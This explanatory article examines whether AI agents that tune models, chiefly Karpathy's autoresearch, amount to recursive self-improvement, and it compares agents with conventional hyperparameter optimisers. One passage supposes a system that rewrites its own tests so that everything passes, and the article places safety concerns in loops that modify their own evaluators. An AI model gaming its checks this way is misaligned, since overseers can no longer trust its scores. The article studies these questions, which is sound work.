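# Is automated tuning by AI agents self-improvement or narrow search?

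## What do these agents do when they tune a model or a workflow?

In automated tuning by AI agents, a language model changes a setting or a piece of code in an AI system, a program measures the result, and the change stays if the score improved. Engineers automated parts of this work, under the name AutoML (automated machine learning), long before language models could write usable code. The agent-driven version drew wide attention in 2026 because one AI system was now changing another. That looks much like recursive self-improvement, the old idea of a machine whose improvements make it better at producing further improvements, though researchers disagree about how close the resemblance is.

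### Weights, settings and scores

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. Its predictions depend on numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds the network text, compares each prediction with the token that actually followed, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, or loss. Engineers also compute the loss on text kept out of training. A low value for this validation loss is a sign that the network has learned patterns that hold for new text, rather than just memorising the training text.

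Before training a network, someone has to choose its hyperparameters, such as the number of layers, how far the weights move at each step (the learning rate) and how much text the network processes per step (the batch size). These choices interact, and theory gives only rough guidance on them, so engineers mostly find good values by training a model, changing something and training again.

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act, see the result and act again. Its workflow, also called a harness or scaffold, is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. Rewriting the workflow changes how the agent behaves without changing the model's weights.

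Any tuning loop also needs a search space, which is the set of candidates it can propose, and an evaluator, which scores them. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) defines a search space of 14 hyperparameters for a language model with about 50 million weights. For example, the number of layers starts at 8 and can range from 4 to 24, and the batch size starts at 524,288 tokens and can range from 65,536 to about 2.1 million. A search over these hyperparameters can find a better number of layers but not a new kind of layer. If an agent may edit the training code itself, the search space is open, since any program that runs is a candidate.

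The evaluator can be a validation loss, a suite of software tests, another model acting as judge, or a person. If the scoring method stays fixed and the loop only proposes candidates and selects among them, it is a narrow search, even if the proposals are clever.

### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, released autoresearch, a small program that has an AI agent carry out a routine of his own. Karpathy (2025) describes the routine in *nanochat*, a compact code base for training a chat model from scratch. He changes something in the code, retrains a 12-layer model for about five minutes and checks whether the change helped.

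*autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) splits the work among three files. The first prepares the training data and contains the evaluation code, and nobody edits it during a run. The second is a training script of about 630 lines that contains the network, the training loop and all the hyperparameters, and the agent may change any of it. The third is a page of plain-English instructions, which the human writes and revises. Under these instructions, the agent may not install new packages or alter the evaluation, and it should prefer simpler code when the scores are equal.

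The human then opens a commercial coding agent such as Claude or Codex in the folder, tells it to read the instructions, and leaves. The agent edits the training script, say by halving the batch size. It trains the small model for exactly five minutes on one GPU (the kind of chip that runs most AI training), and the evaluation code computes the validation score. If the score beats the best so far, the agent keeps the edit and starts the next attempt from it. Otherwise it restores the previous version. The agent runs about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 in a night.

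The fixed time limit affects which changes the agent keeps. In one early run it kept a halved batch size, because smaller batches allow more training steps in five minutes. A month earlier, Karpathy had doubled the batch size to about a million tokens on a larger nanochat model, since bigger models work better with bigger batches. Karpathy acknowledges that the loop finds the best model for a given machine and time budget, so people with different hardware cannot compare their results.

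The score is validation bits per byte. For each token in the validation text, the network has assigned some probability *p* to the token that really came next, and the loss on that token is −ln *p*. The evaluation code adds these losses up and converts them:

bits per byte = (sum of −ln *p* over all tokens) ÷ (ln 2 × number of bytes in the text)

The result is the number of bits needed to store each byte of the text after compressing it with the network's predictions. Uncompressed text takes eight. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens keeps the comparison fair when the vocabulary changes. Suppose one network treats "learning" as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/16, which takes 4 bits. Another splits it into "learn" and "ing", with probabilities of 1/8 and 1/2, which take 3 bits and 1 bit. The second network has half the loss per token, but both predicted the word equally well,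 and both score 0.5 bits per byte because they use 4 bits for 8 bytes.

### What the loop found

The chart Karpathy published at launch covers 83 experiments, of which the agent kept 15. Tan, in *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, lists most of the kept changes, which are modest: the halved batch, a ninth layer, a longer decay of the learning rate towards the end of training, and a shorter attention window for some layers. VentureBeat reported that a separate overnight run of 126 experiments lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697, or 2.8% fewer bits for the same text. When a user asked whether anyone would notice such a difference, Karpathy answered that the aim was performance per unit of computing and that the gains were "real and substantial".

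One of the 15 was not a useful improvement. In a Hacker News discussion that simonpure opened in the launch week, a commenter noticed that the last kept change replaced the random seed 42 with 137. A seed fixes the random numbers used in training, such as the initial weights, so changing it can make a run's result better or worse by luck without changing the method. The rule for keeping changes relies on one number from one run, so it can't separate a lucky seed from a better method. In the later overnight run, seed 137 did not help, and neither did another of the original 15, a gradual warm-up of the learning rate. VentureBeat also relayed a related worry that selecting changes hundreds of times against the same validation text will favour those that suit that text in particular. The usual guard is a test on held-out material that was not used to choose which changes to keep.

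The best-known result came from a longer run, in which Karpathy left an agent working on a 12-layer model for two days. The agent ran about 700 experiments and found about 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then applied all of them together to a larger model. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that this cut training time by 11%.

That figure has a firmer basis than the five-minute scores. It comes from a public contest in the nanochat project to train, as fast as possible on a machine with eight GPUs, a model that outscores OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 on a combination of 22 tests. In the entry that Karpathy wrote for nanochat's *Leaderboard*, the agent's changes carried over from 12 layers to 24 and brought the time down from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Results on the combined test are noisy: seven identical runs of the previous record-holder had scored anywhere from 0.251 to 0.268, against a GPT-2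 threshold of 0.2565. So Karpathy trained the new version five times, and it averaged 0.2690. The speed-up came largely from stopping sooner. With the agent's changes in place he could cut the training text from 9.5 tokens per weight to 8.7 and still end with a slightly lower validation loss than before. (He used a private version of autoresearch for this, so the public code is not quite what produced the record.)

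The agent's 11% gain is respectable in a rough comparison with earlier entries on the same leaderboard, especially since Karpathy thought the code was already well tuned. His own switch to lower-precision arithmetic had saved about 4%, and doubling the batch size had saved about 5%. By far the largest single step, about 27%, came when he replaced the training data with a different dataset, which another contributor had suggested. In the public version of autoresearch, the agent may not edit the file that prepares the data, so a change of that sort is outside its search space.

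Others tried the program within days. Tobias Lütke, the co-founder and chief executive of Shopify, ran it overnight on a model that used internal company data, with instructions to improve both quality and speed. Kahn reports that it ran 37 experiments and improved performance by 19%. That percentage is not comparable to Karpathy's, which measures the time saved in reaching a fixed standard on public code. Lütke's gain was on a private task, and outsiders cannot check how well tuned his model was to begin with.

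### Another model, the agent's own workflow, the next model

In autoresearch, the agent is a large commercial system that tunes a much smaller model. The small model never takes over the agent's job. However good it gets, the agent has the same weights when it proposes the seven-hundredth change as when it proposed the first, along with a longer record of what worked. Some press coverage confused the two. VentureBeat wrote that the agent reads "its own source code", but as Kahn pointed out, that code trains a different model.

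An agent can also rewrite its own workflow. For example, a coding agent that often fails because it does not rerun the tests after its last edit might add that step to its instructions, retry a batch of programming tasks, and keep the new instruction if it solves more of them. Its weights stay the same, but the altered workflow produces the next proposal, so the improver (the part of a system that proposes changes) may itself have changed. Autoresearch comes close to this, but a human revises the instructions. Karpathy does think it is obvious how one would keep refining them to find the version that yields the fastest progress, and according to Tan, he remarked that an AI had written 90% of the file. Still, having an AI draft instructions once differs from running a loop that scores one version against another and keeps the better one.

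The most consequential possibility is that AI systems do the research and engineering that produce their own replacement. In that case the weights change too, and the new model takes over the work. Karpathy expects the leading companies to reach this stage by scaling up what he built. Kahn quotes posts in which Karpathy describes swarms of agents that tune small models and move the most promising ideas to larger and larger scales, while humans contribute "on the edges" if they want to. Karpathy concedes that a leading company's training code is vastly bigger than 630 lines, but calls the remaining work "just engineering". METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, is more cautious about what autoresearch proves. It lists the nanochat speed-ups as anecdotal evidence on how far agents can accelerate AI research, alongside benchmarks and direct measurements of how much agents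 help.

### The dispute

Sceptics argue that Karpathy rediscovered a part of AutoML. A person chose the score, the file and the time limit, and the agent lowered that score. Many of the changes it kept were to settings that a conventional optimiser could also have adjusted, a comparison that Ferreira and colleagues later ran. The agent was no better at research at the end of the night than at the start. In the thread that simonpure opened, Karpathy granted that many of the default changes "seem to be tuning existing hyperparameters" and that the agent seemed unwilling to pursue a research direction creatively. But he called the program "very far from hyperparameter tuning" because the agent can alter code at will and choose each experiment based on the last. Others do see self-improvement, and *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement* presents autoresearch as "the most stripped-down working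 instance" of it. Their best argument is that the loop doesn't require the tuned model to be small or to be different from the agent's own model. The changes that the agent found on a 12-layer model also worked on a 24-layer one, and a company that ran the same procedure on the model inside its own agents would start the next round with a better agent.

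## What does self-improvement mean, and which definitions include tuning?

Both sides in the dispute over autoresearch can point to a published definition of self-improvement that supports them. Some researchers apply the term to any AI system that changes something about itself and keeps the change. Others reserve it for an AI that designs and trains its own replacement without human help. According to *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI*, people often use "self-improving" AI as "magic words" that explain everything. The idea is also decades older than any system it could describe, which adds to the confusion.

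### Good's argument and Schmidhuber's machine

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, stated the classic version of the idea in a 1951 book review quoted in the collection *recursive self-improvement*. He suggested that a machine would probably go from being intellectually inferior to a human to being superior once it "could do its own programming".

Good's better-known argument dates from 1965, and Salvaggio (2026) quotes the core of it in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good started from a machine far beyond humans and did not explain how a weaker one might reach that level, so his definition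 does little to help classify an agent that adjusts batch sizes.

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a design for a program that may rewrite any part of itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote, describes how it works. The program acts in an environment that gives it rewards while it searches for possible changes to its own code. It makes a change only after proving mathematically that the change will raise its expected total future reward. The proof has to allow for every later rewrite, so a change that earned slightly more now but crippled the program's ability to rewrite itself could fail. The program can also rewrite its search procedure and theorem prover.

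The Gödel machine is a theoretical ideal. Recent systems named after it, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, test a change and check the score instead of proving that the change helps. Autoresearch does this too, which is why it kept a random seed that scored well by luck, a change no proof could have supported.

### A fixed optimiser and a recursive one

In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham (2026) collects definitions from Good onwards and credits the phrase "recursive self-improvement" to a 2007 chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky described a "seed AI" designed to understand and modify itself, and expected true recursion only after it had acquired considerable general intelligence.

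In a series of essays in late 2008, Yudkowsky tried to distinguish recursion from ordinary optimisation. Natural selection produces cats, but cats do not change how natural selection works. Scientists build on one another's discoveries, but with much the same brains as the first farmers. In each case the products get better while the process that makes them stays almost the same. He allowed that sex had slightly changed evolution and science had slightly changed human thinking. In a fully recursive AI, the part that does the improving would improve too. According to a summary of his post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, he predicted that such a process would either stall or explode, and would almost never advance at a human pace.

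His essay *Sustained Strong Recursion* uses the example of a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions for a machine. An optimising compiler also makes those instructions run faster. Since a compiler is itself a program, engineers can run it on its own code to get a faster copy. But the new copy translates programs in exactly the same way as the old one, so using it to compile the compiler again produces an identical copy.

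Yudkowsky compares this to buying a single bond. Someone who holds $100,000 in bonds at 5% interest and keeps reinvesting 80% of the interest will have, after *t* years,

100,000 × e^(0.04*t*) dollars.

That is a gain of about $49,000 in the first ten years and $73,000 in the next ten, because earlier gains earn interest too. The compiler speeds itself up once, and that gain leads to no further gains. Autoresearch falls further short of this standard, because Karpathy's agent speeds up the training of a different model rather than itself.

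### What people meant by it in 2025 and 2026

By then the phrase had spread well beyond theorists, and people were using it more loosely. Fortune (2025) quoted a blog post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about scientists who said AI had made them two or three times more productive. Altman granted that this was not the same as an AI updating its own code autonomously, but called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement".

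A year later, in June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* used a much stricter definition, which required an AI system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". The company wrote that this had not happened yet and might never happen. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, this report made the phrase "recursive self-improvement" spread rapidly on social media. Jack Clark, one of the report's two authors, used two meanings in his own newsletter the same month, as Cunningham records. His "maximalist" version is the autonomous design of a successor. In his "prosaic" version, AI companies' productivity speeds up and the speed-up compounds, but people can still be involved in the work.

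Anthropic's report describes a test that closely resembles autoresearch. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model. The new model has to speed the program up as much as it can, and the faster version must pass the same checks as the original. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic calls the newer model's performance superhuman, but only at optimising the steps of a clearly defined experiment. Anthropic says people still chose which problems mattered, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach, so even a speed-up this large doesn't meet its own definition of self-improvement.

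Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a Chinese introduction to recursive self-improvement, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% on OpenAI's "RSI Index", up from 41.7% for GPT-5.5. The index measures how well a model does AI research and engineering, including debugging research systems, optimising training recipes and running machine-learning experiments. OpenAI has not published the full tasks or their weights. The index does not measure whether a model improved through such work would be better at the next round of improvement, so a score of 57.9% does not mean a model is 57.9% of the way to recursive self-improvement.

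### Definitions in the research literature

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) classifies 1,250 papers, about three quarters of them posted in 2026. It defines self-improvement as a system helping to produce a better version of itself or of its outputs, as judged by some evaluator. It distinguishes bounded self-refinement, which works against a fixed, external evaluator and tends to converge, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, which also changes "the criteria or machinery of improvement itself" and has no fixed external anchor. Nearly all of the papers studied bounded refinement. Autoresearch also belongs in that category, since the agent is not allowed to change the evaluation code.

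Ren and colleagues give a formal definition. They write an agent at round *t* as *A*ₜ = (*θ*ₜ, *Σ*ₜ), where *θ* is the weights of the model and *Σ* is the workflow. Self-improvement is then an update

*A*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*A*₁, …, *A*ₜ, *E*ₜ).

Here *E*ₜ is whatever the agent generates by running, such as records of its attempts, criticisms or proposed edits. The rule *U* turns that material into a lasting change to the weights or the workflow. *U* can be a training algorithm that engineers wrote, so an agent can qualify even if it only supplies the experience it is trained on. This definition is looser than the one in the survey's introduction, which describes self-improvement as modifying one's own optimisation mechanisms. In its history section, the survey excludes Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which learned from its games, because its learning algorithm stayed fixed. Many of today's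 agents would be excluded for the same reason.

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) give an even looser definition in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*. A system performs recursive self-improvement if it takes part in modifying itself, keeps the changes, and uses the revised version for later tasks and later modifications. They say part of the idea's appeal is that one improvement might make the next easier, but they do not require this. They also record whether the agent itself, a separate "teacher", or both made each change. When a separate system makes all the changes, it is hard to see why the process should be called "self"-improvement.

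Li, Li and Li (2026), in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, address tuning directly. They argue that what they call recursive self-design is stricter than hyperparameter tuning, and they write ordinary optimisation as

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Ω(*x*ₜ; *D*ₜ), with *D*ₜ₊₁ = *D*ₜ.

A fixed procedure Ω moves from one candidate *x* to the next inside a search space *D* that never changes. In recursive self-design the agent's own design *S* changes instead:

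*S*ₜ₊₁ = Ψ(*S*ₜ, *R*ₜ, *C*ₜ),

where *R* is feedback from tests and *C* is a set of constraints, such as human oversight. By their reckoning, an agent that only changes how often it retries a task provides weak evidence of self-design, while one that builds itself a new editing tool provides stronger evidence. But Ψ has no time subscript either. Something stays fixed here too, and Li and colleagues acknowledge as much about the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite their tools and workflows inside an outer loop that they cannot edit.

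Tuning also counts as self-improvement under the four criteria they apply in practice, because none of them requires a system to modify itself. The criteria are an AI system that can be inspected and modified, an AI-driven process that proposes changes to it, selection by feedback, and the reuse of kept versions in later rounds. Autoresearch meets all four if the small network is taken as the system.

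### What counts as the self

A definition of self-improvement has to say what counts as the self. Otherwise, an agent that speeds up a payroll program would count as self-improving. Limiting the self to the model's weights is the narrowest sensible option, but it seems too narrow because it would exclude an agent that rewrote its workflow and solved twice as many tasks.

Defining the self as a model's weights doesn't fit Anthropic's case either, because if model A designs and trains model B, A's own weights don't change. B is A's successor because it takes over A's work. This suggests defining the self as whatever will make the next round of changes. A rewritten workflow counts under this definition, and so does a new model once it takes over the research, but the small network in autoresearch does not. The definition also accommodates the best argument on the other side, because the same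 edits would become self-improvement if a company applied them to the model that runs its own agents.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, has a much broader view of self-improvement, which includes hyperparameter tuning. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* argues that AI research speeds up because many specialised tools automate routine work and people connect those tools into larger workflows. It rejects the picture of a single entity that rewrites itself. For example, researchers once derived by hand the calculations for adjusting each new kind of network, until the Theano library automated that work and many more people could take up deep learning. Drexler counts tuning as part of the same process. He writes that better search methods often cut its cost tenfold compared with grid search, and that cheaper experiments allow more ambitious research. More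 and more of the tools are themselves AI systems, which the research then improves.

On this view, tuning belongs to recursive improvement even if the tuner never changes, because the whole field improves, including the people who work in it. This is hard to fault as a description of how AI research advances, but it also covers work that is not new. Engineers have used computers to design faster computers for decades, and no one needed a new term for it. Drexler in effect accepts this, since he drops "self" from the name and presents the process as gradual. But a definition this broad can't show whether anything new happened in 2026. That depends on how much of the work still involves people.

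Salvaggio doubts that the loop can do without people. He asks what "precisely" the self is, and answers that every improvement loop depends on an automatic signal that stands in for human judgement. Something, he argues, has to generate that signal and change it when necessary. He compares a sealed system to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound breaks into noise. Copies of one model share the same training, so in his view they lack the variety of input that recursion would need.

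Salvaggio's objection is a good one against the idea of a model improving itself in isolation. It is weaker against autoresearch, where every experiment produces a new measurement on text that the agent did not write. But if the improvement depends partly on measurements and data, the model is only part of what improves, so this reply to Salvaggio moves closer to Drexler's position.

### Persistence, autonomy and generality

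An agent that runs a test, sees it fail and repairs its code ends up with better code, but it starts the next task no better than before. In his guide *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Philipp Schmid warns that people easily mistake such retrying for learning. Chen and colleagues' definition counts it as self-improvement because it covers a system's outputs as well as the system. By that definition, a chatbot improves itself when it rereads a draft and corrects a date. Ren and colleagues exclude such cases by separating the agent's lasting configuration from its temporary state, such as a half-finished plan, which the agent discards when the task ends.

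Persistence is easy to achieve, though. Suppose an autoresearch agent leaves a log of its experiments for the next run. If memory is part of the agent, as both Ren's and Zhou's groups hold, the log is a lasting change to the agent, and the tuning run technically counts as self-improvement. A Bayesian optimiser, a standard tool for hyperparameter search, keeps a similar record. It fits a statistical model to the settings tried so far and their scores, uses that model to pick a setting that looks promising or whose score is uncertain, runs the experiment and fits the model again, so each trial makes the next choice better informed. Hardly anyone would call that self-improvement, and both groups exclude it only because they restrict their definitions to agents built around language models or other large general-purpose models. The optimiser accumulates knowledge about one target, but its method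 of searching stays the same throughout.

Journalists tend to emphasise autonomy. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) defines recursive self-improvement as a model's ability to build better versions of itself "without human guidance". Some such condition is needed, because otherwise a programmer using a compiler to write a better compiler would count as self-improvement. But requiring complete autonomy would exclude too much. It would rule out a company whose AI did all the research while one person spent a minute signing off each new model. It would also rule out EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat wrote in the early 1980s that could edit and test its own rules of thumb. As Ren and colleagues recount, Schmidhuber objected in 1987 that EURISKO's success depended on a user who interpreted its results and pruned bad rules by hand. That is a fair criticism of how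 much the program did alone, but EURISKO did change its own methods.

Autonomy makes more sense as a scale. Chen and colleagues distinguish loops in which a person reviews each change, loops in which an automatic signal selects the changes but people audit the outcome, and loops with no human review. Ajeya Cotra, whose milestones Cunningham includes, instead considers what would happen if either the people or the AI were removed. At "adequacy", the AI can barely keep the work going alone. At "parity", removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the people would. At "supremacy", removing the people would speed up progress.

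A tuning loop can rate high on autonomy, but that is weak evidence of self-improvement. Autoresearch runs all night unattended, but so does a ten-line script that tries settings at random. In both cases, people had already chosen the score and decided what the program could change.

Good's definition also requires generality, meaning competence across many kinds of task, but recursion depends on skill at improving AI. DeepMind's game-playing programs of the late 2010s lacked generality. They learned by playing against themselves, without human games to learn from, and their opponents improved as they did. This could arguably be called self-improvement, but however strong such a program becomes, it will never design a better learning algorithm. A system that could design excellent AI systems and do nothing else would be a clear case of recursive self-improvement, yet a strict demand for generality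 would exclude it. Drexler remarks that "nothing hinges on the generality of any tool", because a collection of narrow tools can be general when people or programs combine them.

### Improving the improver

Schmid's definition requires a lasting change that raises both the system's performance and its ability to produce further improvements. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* similarly requires the system to use its improved version to make the next improvement, so that gains compound. Huxiu's article calls this step ignition and finds no public evidence that any system has reached it, although several run closed loops that produce real gains. Without this condition, Yudkowsky's compiler and most of machine learning would qualify as recursive.

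Self-improvement doesn't require a system to get better at improving itself; only recursive self-improvement does. A person who takes up running improves by getting fitter, even if they get no better at getting fit. Even a Gödel machine could prove that a rewrite will earn it more reward, adopt it, and be no better at finding the next rewrite. So it makes sense to call a system self-improving if it makes a lasting improvement to whatever will make the next changes, and to add "recursive" only if the later version is better at making them.

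A system could meet this stricter standard without causing an explosion. Suppose each round makes a system better at AI research, but by half as much as the round before: 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%. Every version is better at making improvements than the last, yet the total gain levels off at about 21%. David Chalmers's "proportionality thesis", from a 2010 paper that Cunningham quotes, would rule this out by assuming that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Yudkowsky's forecast of a stall or an explosion is also a claim about the returns from each round, and someone can accept his definition of recursion while rejecting the forecast.

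The open-ended category that Chen and colleagues propose also requires the criteria of improvement to change. This condition works badly as part of a definition. A succession of AI systems, each designed by the last and much better than it at AI research, would be close to what Good described. But if all of them were scored on the same fixed set of tests, the process would look like bounded refinement. Conversely, a system that rewrote its tests so that everything passed would change its criteria every round and improve nothing. The Gödel machine doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it may rewrite all its machinery while its reward still comes from outside. The distinction does help in spotting danger, since an outsider can't rely on a score that the system sets for itself. Chen and colleagues place the greatest safety concerns in closed loops that modify their own evaluators.

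### Applying the definitions

The table applies the main definitions to the three kinds of loop and to a Bayesian optimiser. Its answers follow the wording of each definition, and where an answer depends on a measurement, the table gives the condition.

| Definition | Autoresearch tunes a small model | An agent rewrites its own workflow | An AI builds the next model, which takes over | A Bayesian optimiser tunes settings |
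|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good: a machine beyond humans designs better machines | No | No | Yes, if the AI far surpasses people at every intellectual task | No |
| Schmidhuber's Gödel machine: rewrites only after a proof | No | No, it relies on tests | Only with a proof for each change | No |
| Yudkowsky: the optimiser itself improves | No | Only if the new workflow makes better changes | Yes, if the new model is a better designer | No |
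| Anthropic: fully autonomous design of a successor | No | No | Yes, if people play no part | No |
| Clark's "prosaic" sense: compounding productivity in AI companies | Only as a contribution to it | Only as a contribution to it | Yes, even with people in charge, if the speed-up compounds | Only as a contribution to it |
| Chen and colleagues: a better system or better outputs | Yes, bounded | Yes, bounded if the tests stay fixed | Yes, open-ended if the AI also changes the criteria | Yes, bounded, if its settings count as outputs |
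| Ren and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues: a lasting change to the agent | Only through notes the agent keeps | Yes | Yes, if the old model's work shapes the new weights | No, it contains no language model |
| Li and colleagues: their four criteria | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, if it counts as AI-driven |

The definitions classify autoresearch and the Bayesian optimiser in nearly the same way. The classifications differ mainly where a definition specifies a language model or an AI-driven process, which describes the loop's components rather than what it achieves. An agent would deserve more credit than the optimiser only if it found better changes.

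### Which disagreements are about words

Much of the argument over autoresearch is verbal, meaning that both sides expect the same results from every experiment they could run. Enthusiasts and sceptics agree that the agent edited a training script, that the small model's score improved, and that the agent's own weights did not change. They may still disagree about whether to call that self-improvement, but no measurement will settle it. Whether a workflow is part of the "self" is also a choice of terms, as is Altman's use of the phrase for scientists with AI assistants. But by calling such work "larval", Altman also predicts that AI-assisted research will grow into the autonomous kind, which could turn out to be false.

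People have real disagreements about what AI systems can do. One is whether an agent with a rewritten workflow makes better changes than its predecessor did, which an experiment could settle. Another is whether AI will learn to choose research problems well. Anthropic calls it "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods can produce that judgement, but suspects it may be one more skill that models lack for a time and then acquire. Salvaggio thinks the progress so far doesn't support that conclusion, because coding and mathematics have improved under a training method that relies on answers a program can check, and other abilities needed for recursion may not improve with them.

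## Does an AI agent do more than a conventional search algorithm?

In 2026, several groups tested whether agents find better changes than conventional optimisers by giving both the same model to tune and the same number of trials or hours. Agents tend to win when there are very few trials and the problem resembles ones in their training data. Conventional methods tend to catch up or win when the list of settings is fixed and there are many trials.

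### How conventional optimisers choose the next trial

Grid search, which tries every combination of chosen values, is impractical for more than a few settings. With 14 hyperparameters and three values for each, a grid has about 4.8 million points, which would take about 45 years at five minutes per run. Random search draws each setting at random from its allowed range and ignores all earlier results. It works surprisingly well because usually only a few settings matter much, and every trial tests a new value of each.

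Bayesian optimisation does use the earlier results. TPE, the tree-structured Parzen estimator, is a popular version. It sorts the finished trials by score and splits them into a good group, say the best quarter, and the rest. For each setting it then estimates two probability densities: *l*(*x*), for how common the value *x* is in the good group, and *g*(*x*), for how common it is among the rest. The next trial uses the candidate with the highest ratio

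*l*(*x*) ÷ *g*(*x*).

Suppose 40 trials have finished. Learning rates near 0.03 appear in 6 of the best 10 trials but only 3 of the other 30, so their ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6. Rates near 0.1 appear in 2 of the best 10 and 12 of the other 30, so their ratio is 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5. TPE will therefore favour another rate near 0.03. Smoothing keeps the ratio close to 1 in regions with hardly any trials, so TPE sometimes explores those too.

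CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws its trials from a cloud of points around a current best guess:

*x* = *μ* + *σz*, with *z* drawn from a normal distribution with covariance *C*.

Here *μ* is the centre of the cloud, *σ* its overall size and *C* its shape. After each batch of trials, CMA-ES moves the centre towards the best ones and stretches the cloud in the directions that led to them. If deeper networks do well only with lower learning rates, *C* comes to reflect this, and later trials change depth and learning rate together.

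All these methods need someone to list the settings and their ranges first, as did most AutoML. Tools such as Auto-sklearn assemble a whole machine-learning pipeline, but *1GC-7RC* (2026) points out that they search predefined configuration spaces. Neural architecture search does the same for network design: a program combines layers and connections from a fixed set, trains each network or estimates its performance, and keeps the best. A few projects went further. AutoML-Zero evolved entire learning algorithms out of basic mathematical operations, and a search over short programs discovered Lion, a new rule for updating a network's weights. Neither project used a language-model agent, and *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites both as evidence that computers could already automate algorithm design.

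### Nine methods on the autoresearch task

In March 2026, Ferreira and colleagues compared nine methods on the autoresearch task. Each method had 24 hours of training time on one GPU, split into five-minute trials. They ran each method with three random seeds. All methods started from Karpathy's settings, which score about 0.991 bits per byte.

Four methods were conventional: random search, TPE, CMA-ES and SMAC, a Bayesian optimiser whose statistical model is a collection of decision trees. Four relied on a language model. One could only choose values for the 14 hyperparameters, and another could rewrite the training script. The other two were versions of LLAMBO, which replaces the statistical model in Bayesian optimisation with a language model. The ninth method, Centaur, combined CMA-ES with a language model. Most runs used Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, and some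 used Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Method | Mean best score (lower is better) | Standard deviation over three runs | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9763 | 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 11% |
| Agent editing code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC | 0.9778 | 0.0020 | 36% |
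| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 16% |
| Agent editing code, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 12% |
| Agent editing code, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9826 | 0.0004 | 3% |
| LLAMBO, as in its original paper | 0.9862 | 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, Optuna version | 0.9882 | 0.0012 | 61% |
| Agent confined to 14 settings, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 1% |

The clearest result is that the agent confined to the 14 hyperparameters barely improved on the starting point and did worse than random search. Its gap to TPE is about twelve standard errors, so luck is not a plausible explanation. The agent mostly proposed small variations on settings that already worked, and its consecutive trials were only about a seventh as far apart as TPE's.

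At the top of the table the differences are much smaller. TPE beat the code-editing agent with Opus by 0.0002, which is effectively a tie because the standard error of the difference is about 0.0019. Ferreira and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the agent "still falls short". Centaur with Opus beat TPE by 0.0029, or about 2.2 standard errors, but with only three runs per method, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Scores also vary by chance between runs of the same method. The best of the three CMA-ES runs scored 0.9741, almost level with Centaur's average, and the worst scored 0.9829.

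Many trials failed because the proposed network did not fit in the GPU's memory. Ferreira and colleagues argue that avoiding these failures matters more than trying varied settings, but their figures only partly support this. The confined agent had the fewest failures and the worst score of those in the table, while SMAC did well despite failing 36% of the time. Failed trials also ended within 30 seconds, so they used little of the budget. Random search still had about 250 successful trials, compared with about 280 for TPE.

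Both versions of LLAMBO crashed about as often as random search, even though the original version's prompts included every earlier crash. By contrast, TPE and CMA-ES, which keep a numerical summary of what has worked, learned to avoid the settings that caused crashes.

Centaur is designed to combine this record-keeping with a language model's knowledge. CMA-ES proposes every trial, but on 30% of them the language model receives the proposal, the values of *μ*, *σ* and *C*, and the recent results, and may substitute its own choice, which it nearly always does. In one case CMA-ES suggested a batch of 133,143 tokens, and the language model changed it to 131,072, a power of two that suits the hardware. The language model also gave every layer a short attention window to save memory. CMA-ES then updated its cloud of points from the result, as it does after every trial.

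Centaur performed worse when the language model decided more of the trials. With Qwen3.5-27B deciding 80% of them, the score rose to 0.9902 (lower is better). A model with 0.8 billion parameters reached 0.9744 when it decided only 10%, close to Opus's score at 30%, although these variations had just two runs each.

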